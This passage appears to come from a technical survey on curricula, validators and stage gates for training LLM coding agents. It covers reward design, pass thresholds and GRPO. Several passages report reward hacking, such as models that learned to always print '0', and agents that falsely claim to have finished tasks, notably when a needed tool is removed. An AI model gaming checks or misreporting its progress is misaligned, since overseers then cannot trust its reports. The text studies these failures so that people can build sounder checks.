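The factor γ discounts later rewards, and Zhang sets it to 1 in the examples. In the first example, the agent previews renaming a function from "load_data" to "read_data". Errors and warnings fall from 5 to 2, safety rises from 0 to 1, and confidence rises from 0.70 to 0.94. With weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the step earns 0.5 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.24 = 1.924. In the second example, nothing improves and the edit conflicts with the existing code, so the agent receives only the penalty of −0.5.

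The reward is repeatable if the tool is deterministic and the files, the request, and the tool's version and settings stay the same. RLCSF gives credit for fewer errors only when both counts cover the same part of the code. Otherwise an agent could improve its score by checking a smaller file.

When γ is 1 and no tool fails, the step rewards add up to the final potential minus the initial one. An agent therefore gains nothing by creating errors and then fixing them. But it does gain by deleting a function that contains errors, which is one reason to also test the finished work. Zhang likewise describes the reward as guidance to add to a task reward, not a replacement for one. The paper develops this proposal in detail but reports no training run, so it does not measure the reward's effect on a model.

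### Checks on recreated websites

Web agents pose a harder problem, because a developer can't inspect the database of someone else's online shop or reset it after each attempt. Chae and colleagues had a coding agent rebuild real sites from screenshots. Each copy has its own code and database, plus a Python library that lets a validator, but not the web agent, query the site's data. Building a copy and its tasks took 83.5 minutes and cost $3.60 on average. The coding agent attempted 136 sites and produced usable copies of 97, which the researchers used for training.

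A language model then writes each task together with a short validation program. For example, one task asks for the cheapest apartment in Columbus, Ohio, and its price. The program runs the same search through the library and returns the name and price of the first result. This confirms that the task has an answer. The returned name and price then define the judge, a rule that the agent's reply must contain both. The judge gives consistent results as long as the site's data stays the same. Human reviewers found errors in about a quarter of the judges, most often because a reset had refilled a site with different random data. Rerunning the validation programs exposes such errors.

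Chae and colleagues describe the judges as checks on the state of the site, but all those in their printed sample compare text in the agent's reply. This is reasonable for a question about apartments. But in a task based on the electronics shop Best Buy, the agent has to sign in, save two products and report the number of saved items, and the judge accepts exactly "2". An agent could infer that answer from the task's wording without saving anything. A better validator would look in the database for those two products under that account, which the Python library makes possible. Short answers can also match by accident. One judge requires only that the reply include "2", which a plain text search would also find in "12".

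Chae and colleagues fine-tuned models on the attempts that passed, a method called rejection fine-tuning. On WebArena-Lite, a benchmark of sites not used in training, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 7.9% to 13.9%, and that of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. These gains come from the sites, tasks and validators together. The recreated sites also compared favourably with an earlier method that used a model as judge, but the two methods had different tasks and websites too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the validators.

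### DHRCL: from syntax to structure

DHRCL puts several kinds of check in sequence. It trains a model's weights to write single programs and keeps the same kind of problem throughout; the stages change how much each check counts and how strongly each part of a program's text affects the training. The reward has four parts, each between 0 and 1:

- *r*<sub>syntax</sub> is the share of the program's statements and blocks, weighted by length, that parse correctly.
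- *r*<sub>exec</sub> is 1 if the program runs without a crash, a timeout or a memory failure, and 0 otherwise.
- *r*<sub>pass</sub> is the share of unit tests passed.
- *r*<sub>AST</sub> measures how closely the program's structure resembles that of a reference solution, after the system has replaced the programmer's own names with standard ones. AST stands for abstract syntax tree, the form in which a compiler represents code.

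The three stages combine them as follows:

| Stage | Reward for one program |
|---|---|
| Syntax | *r*<sub>pass</sub> + *r*<sub>syntax</sub> + α(*r*<sub>exec</sub> + *r*<sub>AST</sub>) |
| Execution | *r*<sub>pass</sub> + *r*<sub>exec</sub> + α(*r*<sub>syntax</sub> + *r*<sub>AST</sub>) |
| Tests and structure | *r*<sub>pass</sub> + *r*<sub>AST</sub> + α(*r*<sub>syntax</sub> + *r*<sub>exec</sub>) |

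α is the average over the current batch of programs of *r*<sub>syntax</sub> in the first stage, *r*<sub>exec</sub> in the second and *r*<sub>pass</sub> in the third. If only 30% of the programs parse in the first stage, running without a crash adds 0.3 to the reward, and it adds more as more programs parse. The tests count in full in every stage. Training moves to the next stage when results on a separate set of problems stop improving.

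Wang and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and ran each version three times on Qwen3-8B. They scored each version by the average share of problems solved on the first attempt across six benchmarks. Scores varied by 0.2 to 0.3 points between runs.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 44.8 |
| Tests only | 48.4 |
| Tests and syntax | 49.0 |
| Tests and execution | 48.8 |
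| Tests, syntax and execution | 49.7 |
| All four parts, added together with no stages | 49.1 |
| All four parts, stages change at preset times | 49.6 |
| All four parts, stages change when progress stops | 50.3 |

Adding the extra checks gains 1.9 points over a reward based on tests alone, and adding the stages gains 1.2 points over simply summing the checks. Both gains are modest but larger than the variation between runs. No version reversed the stages, so the results don't show that syntax has to come first. The full method took about 11% more time per training step on average than an ordinary pass-or-fail reward, but it matched that reward's final performance in about half as many steps.

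After training with DHRCL, the share of programs that failed to parse, crashed or timed out fell from 22.5% to 13.6%, while the share that ran but gave a wrong answer rose from 32.7% to 36.1%. These results suggest that the early syntax and execution checks made more programs run, but many of the programs that ran were still wrong.

The structural part needs care because it can outweigh correctness. Suppose two programs both parse and run. One passes 90% of the tests and has a similarity of 0.7 to the reference, while the other passes every test but has an unusual design and a similarity of 0.4. In the last stage, the first earns 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6 before the shared terms and the second earns 1 + 0.4 = 1.4, so training would favour the program that fails some tests. Wang and colleagues call the measure a weak guide to structure and don't treat it as evidence that two programs do the same thing.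 It raised the score by 0.6 points on these short problems, but it should not be used in a gate.

### Nine tests out of ten

DHRCL rewards partial success, while a gate usually requires a complete pass. If a program passes *k* of *n* tests, a partial reward is *k*/*n*, and an all-or-nothing reward is 1 when *k* = *n* and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the crash-recovery stage has ten tests. Nine store and read values in ordinary ways, and the tenth kills the store in the middle of a write. The code from stage 2 already passes the nine, so under the partial reward an agent scores 0.9 for changing nothing. Suppose three rollouts leave the code alone, while a fourth adds a recovery log, passes the crash test and fails six of the other nine. The fourth scores 0.4, below the group's average of 0.775, so training that favours above-average attempts would push the model away from the only attempt that addressed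 the task. The all-or-nothing reward gives all four rollouts zero, which avoids this mistake but leaves the model with nothing to learn from.

*Beyond Binary* (2026) argues for partial rewards on the grounds that all-or-nothing rewards are too rare on hard problems and that a separate model to predict quality is expensive and may be wrong. Since the tests have already run, the developer may as well use their results beyond the overall pass or fail.

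The most direct comparison gives this argument limited support. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three models to write single programs, changing only the reward. Their main model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, improved faster at first with the partial reward. By the end of training, it solved 40.9% of the test problems at the first attempt with the partial reward and 40.6% with the all-or-nothing reward. With 16 attempts per problem, the figures were 55.6% and 57.6%. Qwen3-4B did worse with partial rewards on both measures. Giving harder tests more weight didn't help, and neither did switching to all-or-nothing after the first third of training.

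Li and colleagues' explanation resembles the crash-recovery example. In one problem, each entry of a grid had to become the product of all the other entries. One program multiplied all the entries into a single enormous number and then divided, which passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time. Another took a more promising approach but had a logical error and passed fewer tests, so it received a smaller partial reward. Li and colleagues then examined 392 problems on which no attempt had passed every test, using a language model to separate nearly correct programs from those on the wrong track. In 57.4% of the problems, the partial reward encouraged a program on the wrong track while discouraging a nearly correct one.

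In the DHRCL experiments, training with partial reward led to a score of 48.4, against 47.9 with all-or-nothing reward, and reached the same level in 21% fewer steps. Both studies show that partial credit can speed up early training, but neither found a large gain at the end. Both trained models that answer once. Early speed may matter more for an agent that works for hours on one stage, because it may complete few attempts.

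Rewarding programs merely for running also risks teaching models to seek that reward without solving the problem. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives a program 0.2 if it parses, a total of 0.4 if it also runs without an error and 0.6 if it prints anything. The remaining 0.4 depends on the tests. It uses this scale because many failed programs had printed nothing. But *Agnostics* (2025) gave only 0.2 to a program that ran and produced a wrong answer, and its models still learned to exploit the reward. Some ignored the problem and always printed "0".

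The all-or-nothing rule is the right default for a gate. *AgentLens* passes a task only if every check passes, but it also records the share of checks passed, which helps a developer see how far off a failure was. If training needs partial credit, the developer can give credit only for tests that failed before the stage began, and no credit if a test that used to pass now breaks. Under this rule, the unchanged store earns 0 instead of 0.9. Splitting the stage into smaller ones is another way to get some full passes.

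### Validators for the crash-recovery stage

Each check has to follow from the instructions. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models write validators, which rejected correct work more often than they accepted faulty work. One validator for a banking task omitted a harmless lookup from its list of permitted actions, so it rejected every correct solution that used the lookup. The model's own trial runs had never included that lookup. This suggests tracing each condition back to the task, then trying a correct solution that differs from the one the validator's author had in mind.

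For the third stage of the key-value store, the rule is that every confirmed write must survive a sudden stop. These checks would test it:

| Check | What the validator does | A wrong program that it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Compiles the store and checks its types | The recovery code calls a function that the agent has since renamed |
| Earlier stages | Repeats the tests from stages 1 and 2 | The store now refuses empty values, because its log uses them to mark unfinished entries |
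| Kill after a reply | Waits until the store confirms a write, kills it at once, restarts it and reads the value | The store confirms each write immediately but saves to its file once a second |
| Kill during a write | Kills the store at many random moments and looks for damaged values | The store overwrites its only data file, and a kill leaves half a file |
| Repeated crashes | Mixes thousands of random writes, reads and kills, and compares the results with an in-memory table | Recovery skips a half-written log entry but leaves it in place; the next recovery stops there and loses everything after it |
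| Fresh machine | Copies only the data folder to a new container and starts the store there | A helper process keeps the values in memory and survives the kill |
| Power failure | Uses a simulated disk that drops any data the store has not forced onto it | The store hands its data to the operating system and never forces it to disk |
| Time limit | Times 1,000 writes to a store that already holds 100,000 values | The store writes a complete new copy of its data for every change |

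The power-failure check is easy to overlook. When a validator kills only the store, the operating system still holds the data it has received and writes it to disk later, so a store with the fault this check catches passes every earlier row. The instructions must state that "a sudden stop" includes a power failure and give the time limit. Otherwise, the validator would fail an agent for breaking rules the agent was never shown.

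The validator must also accept different correct behaviours. If the store is killed before it confirms a write, the key may hold either the old value or the new one, and the comparison table must allow both. A developer can test this with two correct stores, one that appends each change to a log and one that keeps each value in its own file and replaces it in a single step. Both should pass every row. Each of the eight wrong programs should fail at least the check beside it. If one passes that check, the developer needs to fix the check before giving the stage to any agent.

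A cruder screen suits developers who generate validators by the hundred. For *InternBootcamp*, a collection of reasoning tasks, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) had a language model attempt the problems and discarded validators that accepted fewer than 3% or more than 85% of its answers. Writing the eight wrong programs is worth the effort for a single stage that an agent may spend hours on.

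## Deciding when the agent advances

The rule for advancing an agent should depend on what carries over to the next stage. If the accepted code carries over, as in the key-value store, needing thirty attempts to write it doesn't make the code worse. If only the agent's ability carries over, a single pass is weak evidence that the agent is ready to advance.

### One pass, a pass rate or several readings

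If an agent advances after its first pass, it can reach the next stage while still failing most attempts at the previous one. For example, an agent that passes a stage in 10% of its rollouts has a 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup> ≈ 88% chance of passing at least once in 20 tries.

A gate can instead require at least *m* passes in a batch of *n* rollouts. If each rollout passes independently with probability *p*, the chance that the gate opens is

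P(open) = Σ<sub>k=m…n</sub> C(*n*, *k*) *p*<sup>k</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>n−k</sup>

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* rollouts out of *n*. With 16 passes required out of 20, an agent with a 60% pass rate gets through about 5% of the time and one with a 90% pass rate about 96%. The size of the batch matters as much as the threshold. Four passes out of five is also 80%, but that gate admits the 60% agent 34% of the time.

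Retesting weakens the rule. If the 60% agent takes the 20-rollout test ten times without improving, its chance of passing at least once rises to 1 − 0.949<sup>10</sup>, or about 41%. One remedy is to require a good pass rate on several batches in a row. The table compares these rules for three agents whose ability stays the same.

| The gate opens on | 10% agent | 60% agent | 90% agent |
|---|---|---|---|
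| One pass within 20 tries | 88% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 16 of 20, tested once | under 0.1% | 5% | 96% |
| 16 of 20, tested up to ten times | under 0.1% | 41% | over 99% |
| 15 of 20 in each of the first three tests | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 97% |
| 15 of 20 in three tests running, at any point in ten | under 0.1% | 1.4% | over 99% |

Three readings take at least 60 rollouts. That adds little work during training, which produces rollouts anyway, but it is a lot for a stage that takes an agent hours. A developer can shorten a test without changing the decision by stopping once the result is certain. If a test requires 16 passes out of 20, an agent can no longer pass after its fifth failure. An agent that passes 10% of the time reaches that point after five or six rollouts on average, and one that passes 60% of the time reaches it after about 12.

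For a single program, one pass is enough if the validator is thorough, but when the validator uses random inputs, repeated submissions can let faulty code pass by chance. Suppose a key-value store loses data 2% of the time when it is killed, and the validator kills it 100 times at random moments. The validator catches the fault 87% of the time. If the agent submits the same code ten times, and the validator picks new moments each time, the faulty store has a 76% chance of passing at least once. The gate should refuse code that hasn't changed since the last failure, and the validator should rerun the random seeds that exposed a fault before it tries new ones.

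### Thresholds in a working curriculum

*Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually complete set of rules for when an agent advances. Its agent is a small neural network that learns to play Craftax, a survival game with several underground floors and 67 achievements, such as making an iron pickaxe or entering the mines. The agent isn't a language model, but the rules use only success rates, so a developer could apply them to an LLM agent.

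Training runs in sessions. After each one, the system takes the *n* attempts at a task that finished in the last 40% of the session, counts the *k* successes, and updates a smoothed success rate:

*p̂* ← 0.5(*k*/*n*) + 0.5*p̂*

If the smoothed rate stands at 0.5 and the agent then succeeds in 90% of its attempts in every session, the readings are 0.70, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.875. One lucky session can't lift the rate far, and one bad session can't sink it. The main rules are these:

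| Decision | Condition |
|---|---|
| Open a task about reaching a deeper floor | The success rate on its easier neighbour is at least 0.50 |
| Make a softened task harder | The last three readings average at least 0.85 |
| Make a softened task easier | The current reading is below 0.40 |
| Count a task as learned | Three readings in a row are at least 0.75 |
| Withdraw that status | The reading stays below 0.45 for three updates |

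A task counts as learned based on measurements from ordinary play in the original game, each covering at least 100 finished attempts. Success on a softened version of the task, such as one in which enemies do less damage, therefore doesn't count.

A separate counter tracks success on the practice tasks. It goes up by one when the reading is at least 0.75, resets to zero when the reading is below 0.65, and otherwise stays the same. With readings of 0.76, 0.70, 0.77 and 0.76, the counter reaches three, whereas a rule requiring three consecutive readings of at least 0.75 would have reset at the second reading. The gap between the two thresholds keeps a small dip from erasing earlier progress. For the same reason, the curriculum grants learned status at 0.75 but doesn't withdraw it until 0.45. With a single threshold, an agent near it would move back and forth between stages.

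These numbers are working settings, and there is no evidence that they are the best. Zhu and colleagues tried removing parts of the system, but none of those trials varied the thresholds. When they froze each task's difficulty at its starting value, the average score in the game fell only from 46.7 to 46.1, which is within the variation between runs. The reason for adjusting difficulty is still plausible. Li and colleagues note in their survey that training tends to become unstable on material that is far too hard for the model and stops producing gains on material that is too easy.

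### Testing the gate

A gate can advance an agent too early or hold it back too long, and a developer can check for these errors with two simple tests from *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026). The paper analyzes a simulated humanoid robot that was trained on one laptop to lift a leg. The curriculum made the target movement larger whenever the error in the joint angles, averaged over all joints and the whole movement, was below 0.25 radians. It did so seven times, 41 to 44 training iterations apart, when the shortest permitted gap was about 42. The gate therefore opened practically every time it could, even though the robot kept both feet on the ground and its hip missed the target by 1.03 radians (59 degrees).

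The average hid the failure. If one joint misses by *e*\* during a fraction ρ of the movement, and no other error is larger than ε, then the average over *J* joints is at most

ρ*e*\*/*J* + ε

If one of ten joints misses its target by 1.03 radians for 30% of the movement, the average error rises by only 0.03 radians. Bora proposes using the largest error instead, and checking directly that the lifted foot carries almost no weight. The all-or-nothing rule for software checks also prevents an average from hiding a single failure.

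The first test, then, is to count how often the gate has returned "fail". Bora puts this in terms of information. Let *G* be the gate's decision and *C* the competence it should detect. If *G* is always "pass", its entropy *H*(*G*) is zero, and so is the mutual information *I*(*G*; *C*), so the decision gives no information about competence. A gate that has never returned "fail" may still work, since every agent so far may have been good enough. The developer can settle the question by submitting work that should fail, such as the eight wrong programs for the crash-recovery stage.

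The other test is to run a reference solution through the gate. In the robot study, one condition required the foot to be in the air for 50% of the lifting movement, but in the reference movement at half size it was in the air for only about 30%. Training towards that reference could therefore never have opened the gate. The reference should go through the complete rule as well as the validator, because the effect of validator errors depends on how many passes the rule requires. If a validator accepts correct work only 90% of the time, a perfect solution has a 96% chance of passing a gate that requires 16 passes out of 20, but only a 12% chance if the gate requires all 20.

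A threshold that looks low can also block an agent permanently. Before designing their own curriculum, Zhu and colleagues studied another one for Craftax, in which a language model wrote the practice levels and a scheduler released a skill only when the agent's best success rate on each prerequisite had reached 0.30. In the first five runs, success at entering the mines never exceeded 0.20, so 27 of the 67 achievements stayed locked to the end. Three of the locked skills were learnable. When Zhu and colleagues made them depend on entering the dungeon instead, the agent's success at defeating one of the mine's monsters rose from 4.5% to 14.4% in the run they report in detail. Randomly shuffling the prerequisites worked just as well, giving 15.0%. The reference material given to the level-writing model also changed, which confounds the comparison, but the results suggest that keeping skills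 locked did more harm than teaching them in the wrong order.

This difference did not show in the overall score. Runs with the scheduler and its related rules averaged 44.6 points, and runs without them averaged 44.5, but success rates against the same monster were 2.3% with the rules and 16.7% without. A developer should therefore look at results for each stage, including those still locked. It helps to let the agent attempt a locked stage occasionally, purely for measurement.

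Two further precautions from the robot study apply to any gate. The first is to test the agent under the conditions in which it will later work. During training, the robot's controller added random variation to its movements, and a measure of foot height reached 61–69% of its target. Without the variation, the controller didn't lift the foot at all. A language model's output also depends on its sampling settings, so the gate should use the settings planned for later stages. The second is to save the curriculum's state along with the model. When the robot's training resumed from a saved copy, a speed curriculum that had reached 1.7 metres per second restarted at 1.0 and did not rise again for 2,000 iterations.

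### Who declares a stage finished

The simplest way to start the check is to let the agent announce that it has finished. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) measured how accurate such announcements are. They asked customer-service agents with fixed weights to end every message with one of four labels: gathering information, ready to act, acted but not finished, or done. A program then replayed the conversation in a fresh copy of the environment to find the true state.

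Of the eleven models that completed the full set of telecoms tasks, four usually left the label out. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right at least 87% of the time before acting and after finishing, but only 6–12% of the time in between. Most of their wrong labels named a state that the task had already left. Newer models had trouble at the end instead. GPT-6 Astra was right in every message in the middle of a task but in only 48% of those after completion, because it kept reporting finished work as unfinished. (That figure ignores a formatting error that would have made all its labels invalid.)

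At a gate, claiming completion too early does little harm because the validator rejects the work, but an agent that never claims completion keeps editing a program that already passes, and may break it. In a trial by Wang and colleagues, a set-up that relied on progress labels had a task completion rate 13 percentage points lower than one that stopped when the agent made no further tool calls. Of the runs with labels, 22.7% ended because a label was missing and only 1.6% because the agent falsely claimed completion. The two set-ups also had different instructions, so the labels may not account for the whole gap.

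Agents falsely claim to have finished a task much more often when they have no way to continue. In scripted tests, Wang and colleagues removed a tool that the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. Claims of completion rose from 6% to 64%, although the task was no closer to being done.

A judge model is a possible middle option. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks*, Bouzenia, Cadar and Pradel (2026) describe an agent they built that installs a program-analysis tool, prepares a software project, and runs the tool on it. The work has four stages. The framework starts the second stage once the container responds to a command, and the agent declares the second and third stages finished. At the end of the fourth, a language model examines the commands and output files, without seeing the agent's reasoning, and either accepts the result or returns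 a reason for rejecting it.

The researchers also re-ran the finished set-ups and inspected the results by hand. Mini-SWE-Agent, a simpler agent that decides for itself when to stop, claimed success on every task with both DeepSeek-V3.2 and the small model GPT-5-nano, but the researchers confirmed only 57% of its results with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 9% with GPT-5-nano. The staged agent did better with DeepSeek-V3.2, at 94% claimed and 91% confirmed. With GPT-5-mini, which also served as its own judge, the figures were 97% and 75%, so the judge accepted many faulty results.

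Bouzenia and colleagues then removed one part of the staged agent at a time, using DeepSeek-V3.2 and a single run over the 35 tasks:

| Version | Confirmed success |
|---|---|
| Full agent | 89% |
| Judge from a different model family | 80% |
| No judge | 69% |
| No stages | 60% |
| Unshortened tool output | 51% |

The agent completed seven fewer tasks without the judge and ten fewer without the stages. The version without stages also lost each stage's separate instructions and tool restrictions, so the drop can't be attributed to the gates alone. A single run is too little evidence to conclude that a judge from another model family is worse.

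If a program can check the result, the program should decide whether the agent advances. The agent's claim that it has finished can trigger the check. The environment can also run the check when the agent stops acting or runs out of time, so that an agent that finishes without saying so still advances.

The environment also has to keep the agent within the open stage. It can do this by describing the state of the work in the prompt or by refusing actions that don't fit it. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, compared these options on projects in which a user asks for steps out of order, cancels one, and mentions finished ones again. The agent had to carry out every permitted step exactly once. These are the results for ten-step projects with Qwen3-235B, whose weights stayed fixed:

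| What the agent had | No reasoning before each turn | Reasoning before each turn |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 38% | 80% |
| An accurate checklist | 55% | 80% |
| An instruction for each request, such as "already done" | 84% | 88% |
| The instruction, and a gate that refuses wrong actions | 98% | 95% |

Without reasoning, the agent often repeated a step that the checklist it was shown marked as done. The score in the last row is close to the maximum by design, since a program that attempts every request scores 99% behind the same gate. The lead over plain instructions is also uncertain, because it was no longer statistically significant when Zhang and colleagues stopped counting order codes that the agent had only quoted while declining a request.

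How well enforcement works depends on the gate's accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues introduced errors into the gate's record of the project, an average of about two per project, success fell from 98% to 41%. In another test, the gate had to judge from free text whether a task was due. Qwen3.6-35B, a smaller model, scored 55% with this gate and 63% without one, mainly because the gate refused correct actions. On an airline customer service benchmark, a gate raised Qwen3-235B's score from 39% to 54% but made no difference to Qwen3.6-35B, which seldom broke the rules even without a gate.

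Strict enforcement is better suited to a staged curriculum than to most of these settings. The environment has a record of which stages the agent has passed, and it can withhold the next stage's files based on that record alone.

### What the agent is told after a failure

*FeatureArc*'s gates record a failure silently and let the agent carry on. A gate that holds the agent back must at least report the failure to it, and the timing of that report matters. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the agent normally learned of a refused action only on the next turn. In 70 of 86 refusals, Qwen3.6-35B's reply to the user read as if the work had been done. Notifying the agent immediately eliminated the problem.

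Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, tested how much more the message should contain. Their system, VeriHarness, gave two fixed models 50 small text-adventure games, with four attempts per game. In each attempt, the model wrote a plan of up to four commands, which a program executed. In one game, a plan to go east, open a chest and take a spork failed because the chest was already open. The plain error message stated only that the command at a given position was not admissible. Fuller messages also repeated the rejected command, and the fullest listed up to 12 commands that the game would have accepted at that point.

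| Message after a failure | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain error | 28% | 16% |
| Position and rejected command | 36% | 18% |
| Position, rejected command and permitted commands, in prose | 70% | 58% |
| The same, as labelled fields | 72% | 58% |

The fullest message raised success by 44 and 42 percentage points over the plain error, and the list of permitted commands accounted for 36 and 40 of those points. Success was almost the same whether the information came as prose or labelled fields.

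These gains probably overstate what a coding agent can expect. In a two-step game, a list of 12 permitted commands nearly contains the answer, as it did with the spork. A compiler can sometimes give similar help by suggesting existing functions when a name is misspelled, but no validator can list the correct ways to recover from a crash. Ray and Goyal recommend reporting the location, the observed result and the expected result where the validator knows them. For the key-value store, that might be "after a stop during write 212, key 'colour' returned nothing; expected 'blue' or 'green'". This message describes the fault without revealing when the next kill will happen.

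Feedback also doesn't help with a fault that the check misses. In a small trial with 15 programming problems, Qwen's first answers all passed the one visible test, so the system sent no feedback. Hidden tests later showed that one of the answers was wrong.

The timing of a validator's error message matters most when a run takes a lot of computing time. *LatticeMind* (Vegh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for calculating the properties of materials, where one stage often needs a file from the stage before and a single run can take hours on a supercomputer. An agent first writes a contract that lists the stages, the files each must produce or use, and the checks before each action. A program compares the prepared files with the contract and the solver's rules, and the calculation starts only if they match. If a check fails, the error message goes back to the step that wrote the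 faulty file, and that step gets a limited number of attempts to repair it.

With this arrangement, three fixed models reproduced the reference values in all 44 test cases. Of the 132 runs, 119 passed the checks at once and 13 passed after one repair. Vegh and colleagues also tested eight versions of the system on 23 of the cases, three times each. The contract gave the largest single gain. A version that repaired its files only after the calculation had failed reached 71%, compared with 100% for the full system. One likely reason is that a wrong file doesn't always make a calculation fail. A stage that reads an old file can finish normally with a wrong result, and then nothing prompts a repair.

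VeriHarness and LatticeMind both guide fixed models, so they improve the attempt without improving the model. An agent that passes with a list of permitted commands may still fail without one. If a pass is meant to show that the agent is ready for harder work, the gate should count only rollouts with the same amount of help that later stages will give. A model that gets hints during training may also learn to depend on them.

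### When the agent is stuck

Every gate needs a limit on attempts, but a low limit will cut off some agents that would have passed with more tries. After 20 straight failures, the agent's true pass rate could still be as high as 14%, since an agent with that rate fails 20 times in a row about 5% of the time. After 60 straight failures, the true rate could still be as high as 5%. Twenty failures are therefore poor evidence that the agent can't pass the stage.

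Unlimited attempts can take a lot of time and money, however. Bouzenia and colleagues limited each task to 120 steps, five hours and $2. Across their agents, failed runs took about four times as long as successful ones and used 2.8 times as many steps. Signs of trouble often appeared early. Among the staged agent's failed runs, a third contained at least three consecutive compilation errors that it didn't resolve, and 23% contained five or more rejections by the judge. A gate can detect such patterns and intervene before the budget runs out.

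When developers step in, they should change more than the number of attempts. Ray and Goyal raised the number of attempts from four to eight in a subset of 15 games. With the plain error message, Qwen still won four games and Llama still won two. With the fullest message, the extra attempts brought each model one or two more wins. Improving the message is therefore the easiest remedy to try, once the developer has confirmed that the reference solution still passes.

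If that fails, the agent can practise on an easier variant. The Craftax curriculum makes a task slightly easier when success drops below 0.40, and removes that help in larger steps once success is high. It can also start the agent with some of the materials it needs. For the crash-recovery stage of the key-value store, an easier variant might kill the store only between writes, or supply a working log format and leave the agent to write the recovery code. The gate should still require the original stage, as the Craftax rules do, because an agent that has passed only the easier variant hasn't shown that its store survives being killed during a write.

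Most of the later failures in *FeatureArc* involved an earlier defect, so an agent that keeps working on the current stage may be changing the wrong code. Where the stages build one program, the environment can undo any damage from failed attempts by restoring the code that the last gate accepted. If new attempts from that point fail in the same way, the environment should reopen the earlier stage. For the store that saves only at shutdown, that means going back to stage 2 and asking for a different storage method. Keeping two or three accepted versions of each stage would make this quicker, since the agent could continue from another design immediately.

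When the stages are separate tasks, the agent can go back and practise an earlier one. The Craftax curriculum sends it back by withdrawing a task's learned status, which catches skills the agent has lost while learning others. A curriculum of separate tasks can also postpone a task, as *Voyager* did. The Craftax system gives part of its selection weight to tasks the agent hasn't practised recently, so an early failure doesn't exclude a task for good. Skipping a stage is much riskier when the stages build one program. If an agent skips crash recovery and goes on to serve several clients, it is adding features to a store that still loses data, and every later test that involves a restart may fail for that reason.

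## How an agent learns from passes and failures

An agent gets better at later tasks only if its weights are updated or it can reuse stored material from earlier attempts. A gate's decision doesn't do either by itself.

### Comparing rollouts of the same task

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a training algorithm that needs only the validator's pass-or-fail results on several attempts at one task. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a variant of proximal policy optimization (PPO) that uses less compute. PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict how much reward to expect, and strengthens behaviour that earns more than predicted. GRPO drops the value model and compares each attempt's reward with the average for the group of attempts.

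The model first makes *G* rollouts of the task, and the validator gives each one a reward *R*<sub>i</sub> of 1 or 0. The algorithm then calculates an advantage for each rollout. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes it like this for pass-or-fail rewards:

*A*<sub>i</sub> = (*R*<sub>i</sub> − mean(*R*<sub>1</sub>, …, *R*<sub>G</sub>)) / std(*R*<sub>1</sub>, …, *R*<sub>G</sub>)

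Suppose two of eight rollouts pass the crash-recovery stage of the key-value store. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each pass has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If six of the eight pass instead, each pass has an advantage of 0.58 and each failure −1.73, so in both cases a rollout with the rarer result counts for more than one with the common result.

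The last step changes the weights. For each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model wrote, let ρ be its probability under the new weights divided by its probability when the model wrote it. GRPO adjusts the weights to increase the average of

min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − *c*, 1 + *c*)*A*)

over all the tokens. The clip function keeps ρ between the two limits. With *c* = 0.2, making a token from a passing rollout more than 20% likelier brings no further benefit, which limits how far one lucky batch can move the model. Lambert notes that the standard version also has a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

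Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. Training therefore makes an hour of pointless edits more likely if the agent eventually passes, and a good recovery log less likely if the agent fails because it misspelled a file name. Training can separate useful actions from useless ones only by comparing many rollouts. Shorter stages should reduce this problem, since each pass-or-fail result covers less work.

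When all the rollouts in a group pass, or all fail, each reward equals the average. Every advantage is then zero, and the validator's verdicts have no effect on the weights. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoScaffold*, give the chance that a group contains both passes and failures when each rollout passes independently with probability *p*:

*u*(*p*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>G</sup> − *p*<sup>G</sup>

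For groups of eight, the formula gives these values:

| Pass rate | Chance that the group gives a signal |
|---|---|
| 0.81% | 6% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 30% | 94% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 8% |

An agent learns about as little from a stage it has almost mastered as from one it can hardly ever pass. This is a reason to set the gate below 100% when training the model. Larger groups of rollouts help when the pass rate is low. With 64 rollouts, a task with a pass rate of 0.81% gives a signal 41% of the time, but this takes eight times the work of a group of 8.

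### What dividing the task saves

The first row of the table comes from a task with four parts, each of which succeeds 30% of the time if the part before it has succeeded. The whole task succeeds in 0.3<sup>4</sup> = 0.81% of attempts, so the first pass takes 1/0.0081 ≈ 123 attempts on average. If the agent can instead practise each part in turn, starting from a successful version of the part before, it needs an average of 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3 attempts per part, or about 13 in total. Each of these attempts covers only one part, while the attempts at the whole task cover about 494 parts in total if they all run to the end.

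Training with GRPO benefits in the same way. A group of eight rollouts gives a learning signal 6% of the time on the whole task and 94% of the time on a single part. The model therefore needs an average of about 127 rollouts to produce one useful group on the whole task, but only 8.5 on a single part.

The calculation depends above all on the agent keeping its success on earlier parts as it moves to later ones. Saving the accepted code ensures this when all the stages build one program, but not when they are separate tasks. In that case, an agent that has passed each of four parts once, but still succeeds at each only 30% of the time, completes the whole task 0.81% of the time. If practice raises its success rate on every part to 90%, it completes the whole task 66% of the time. If the first three parts slip back to 60% while the agent practises the fourth, it completes the whole task only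 19% of the time.

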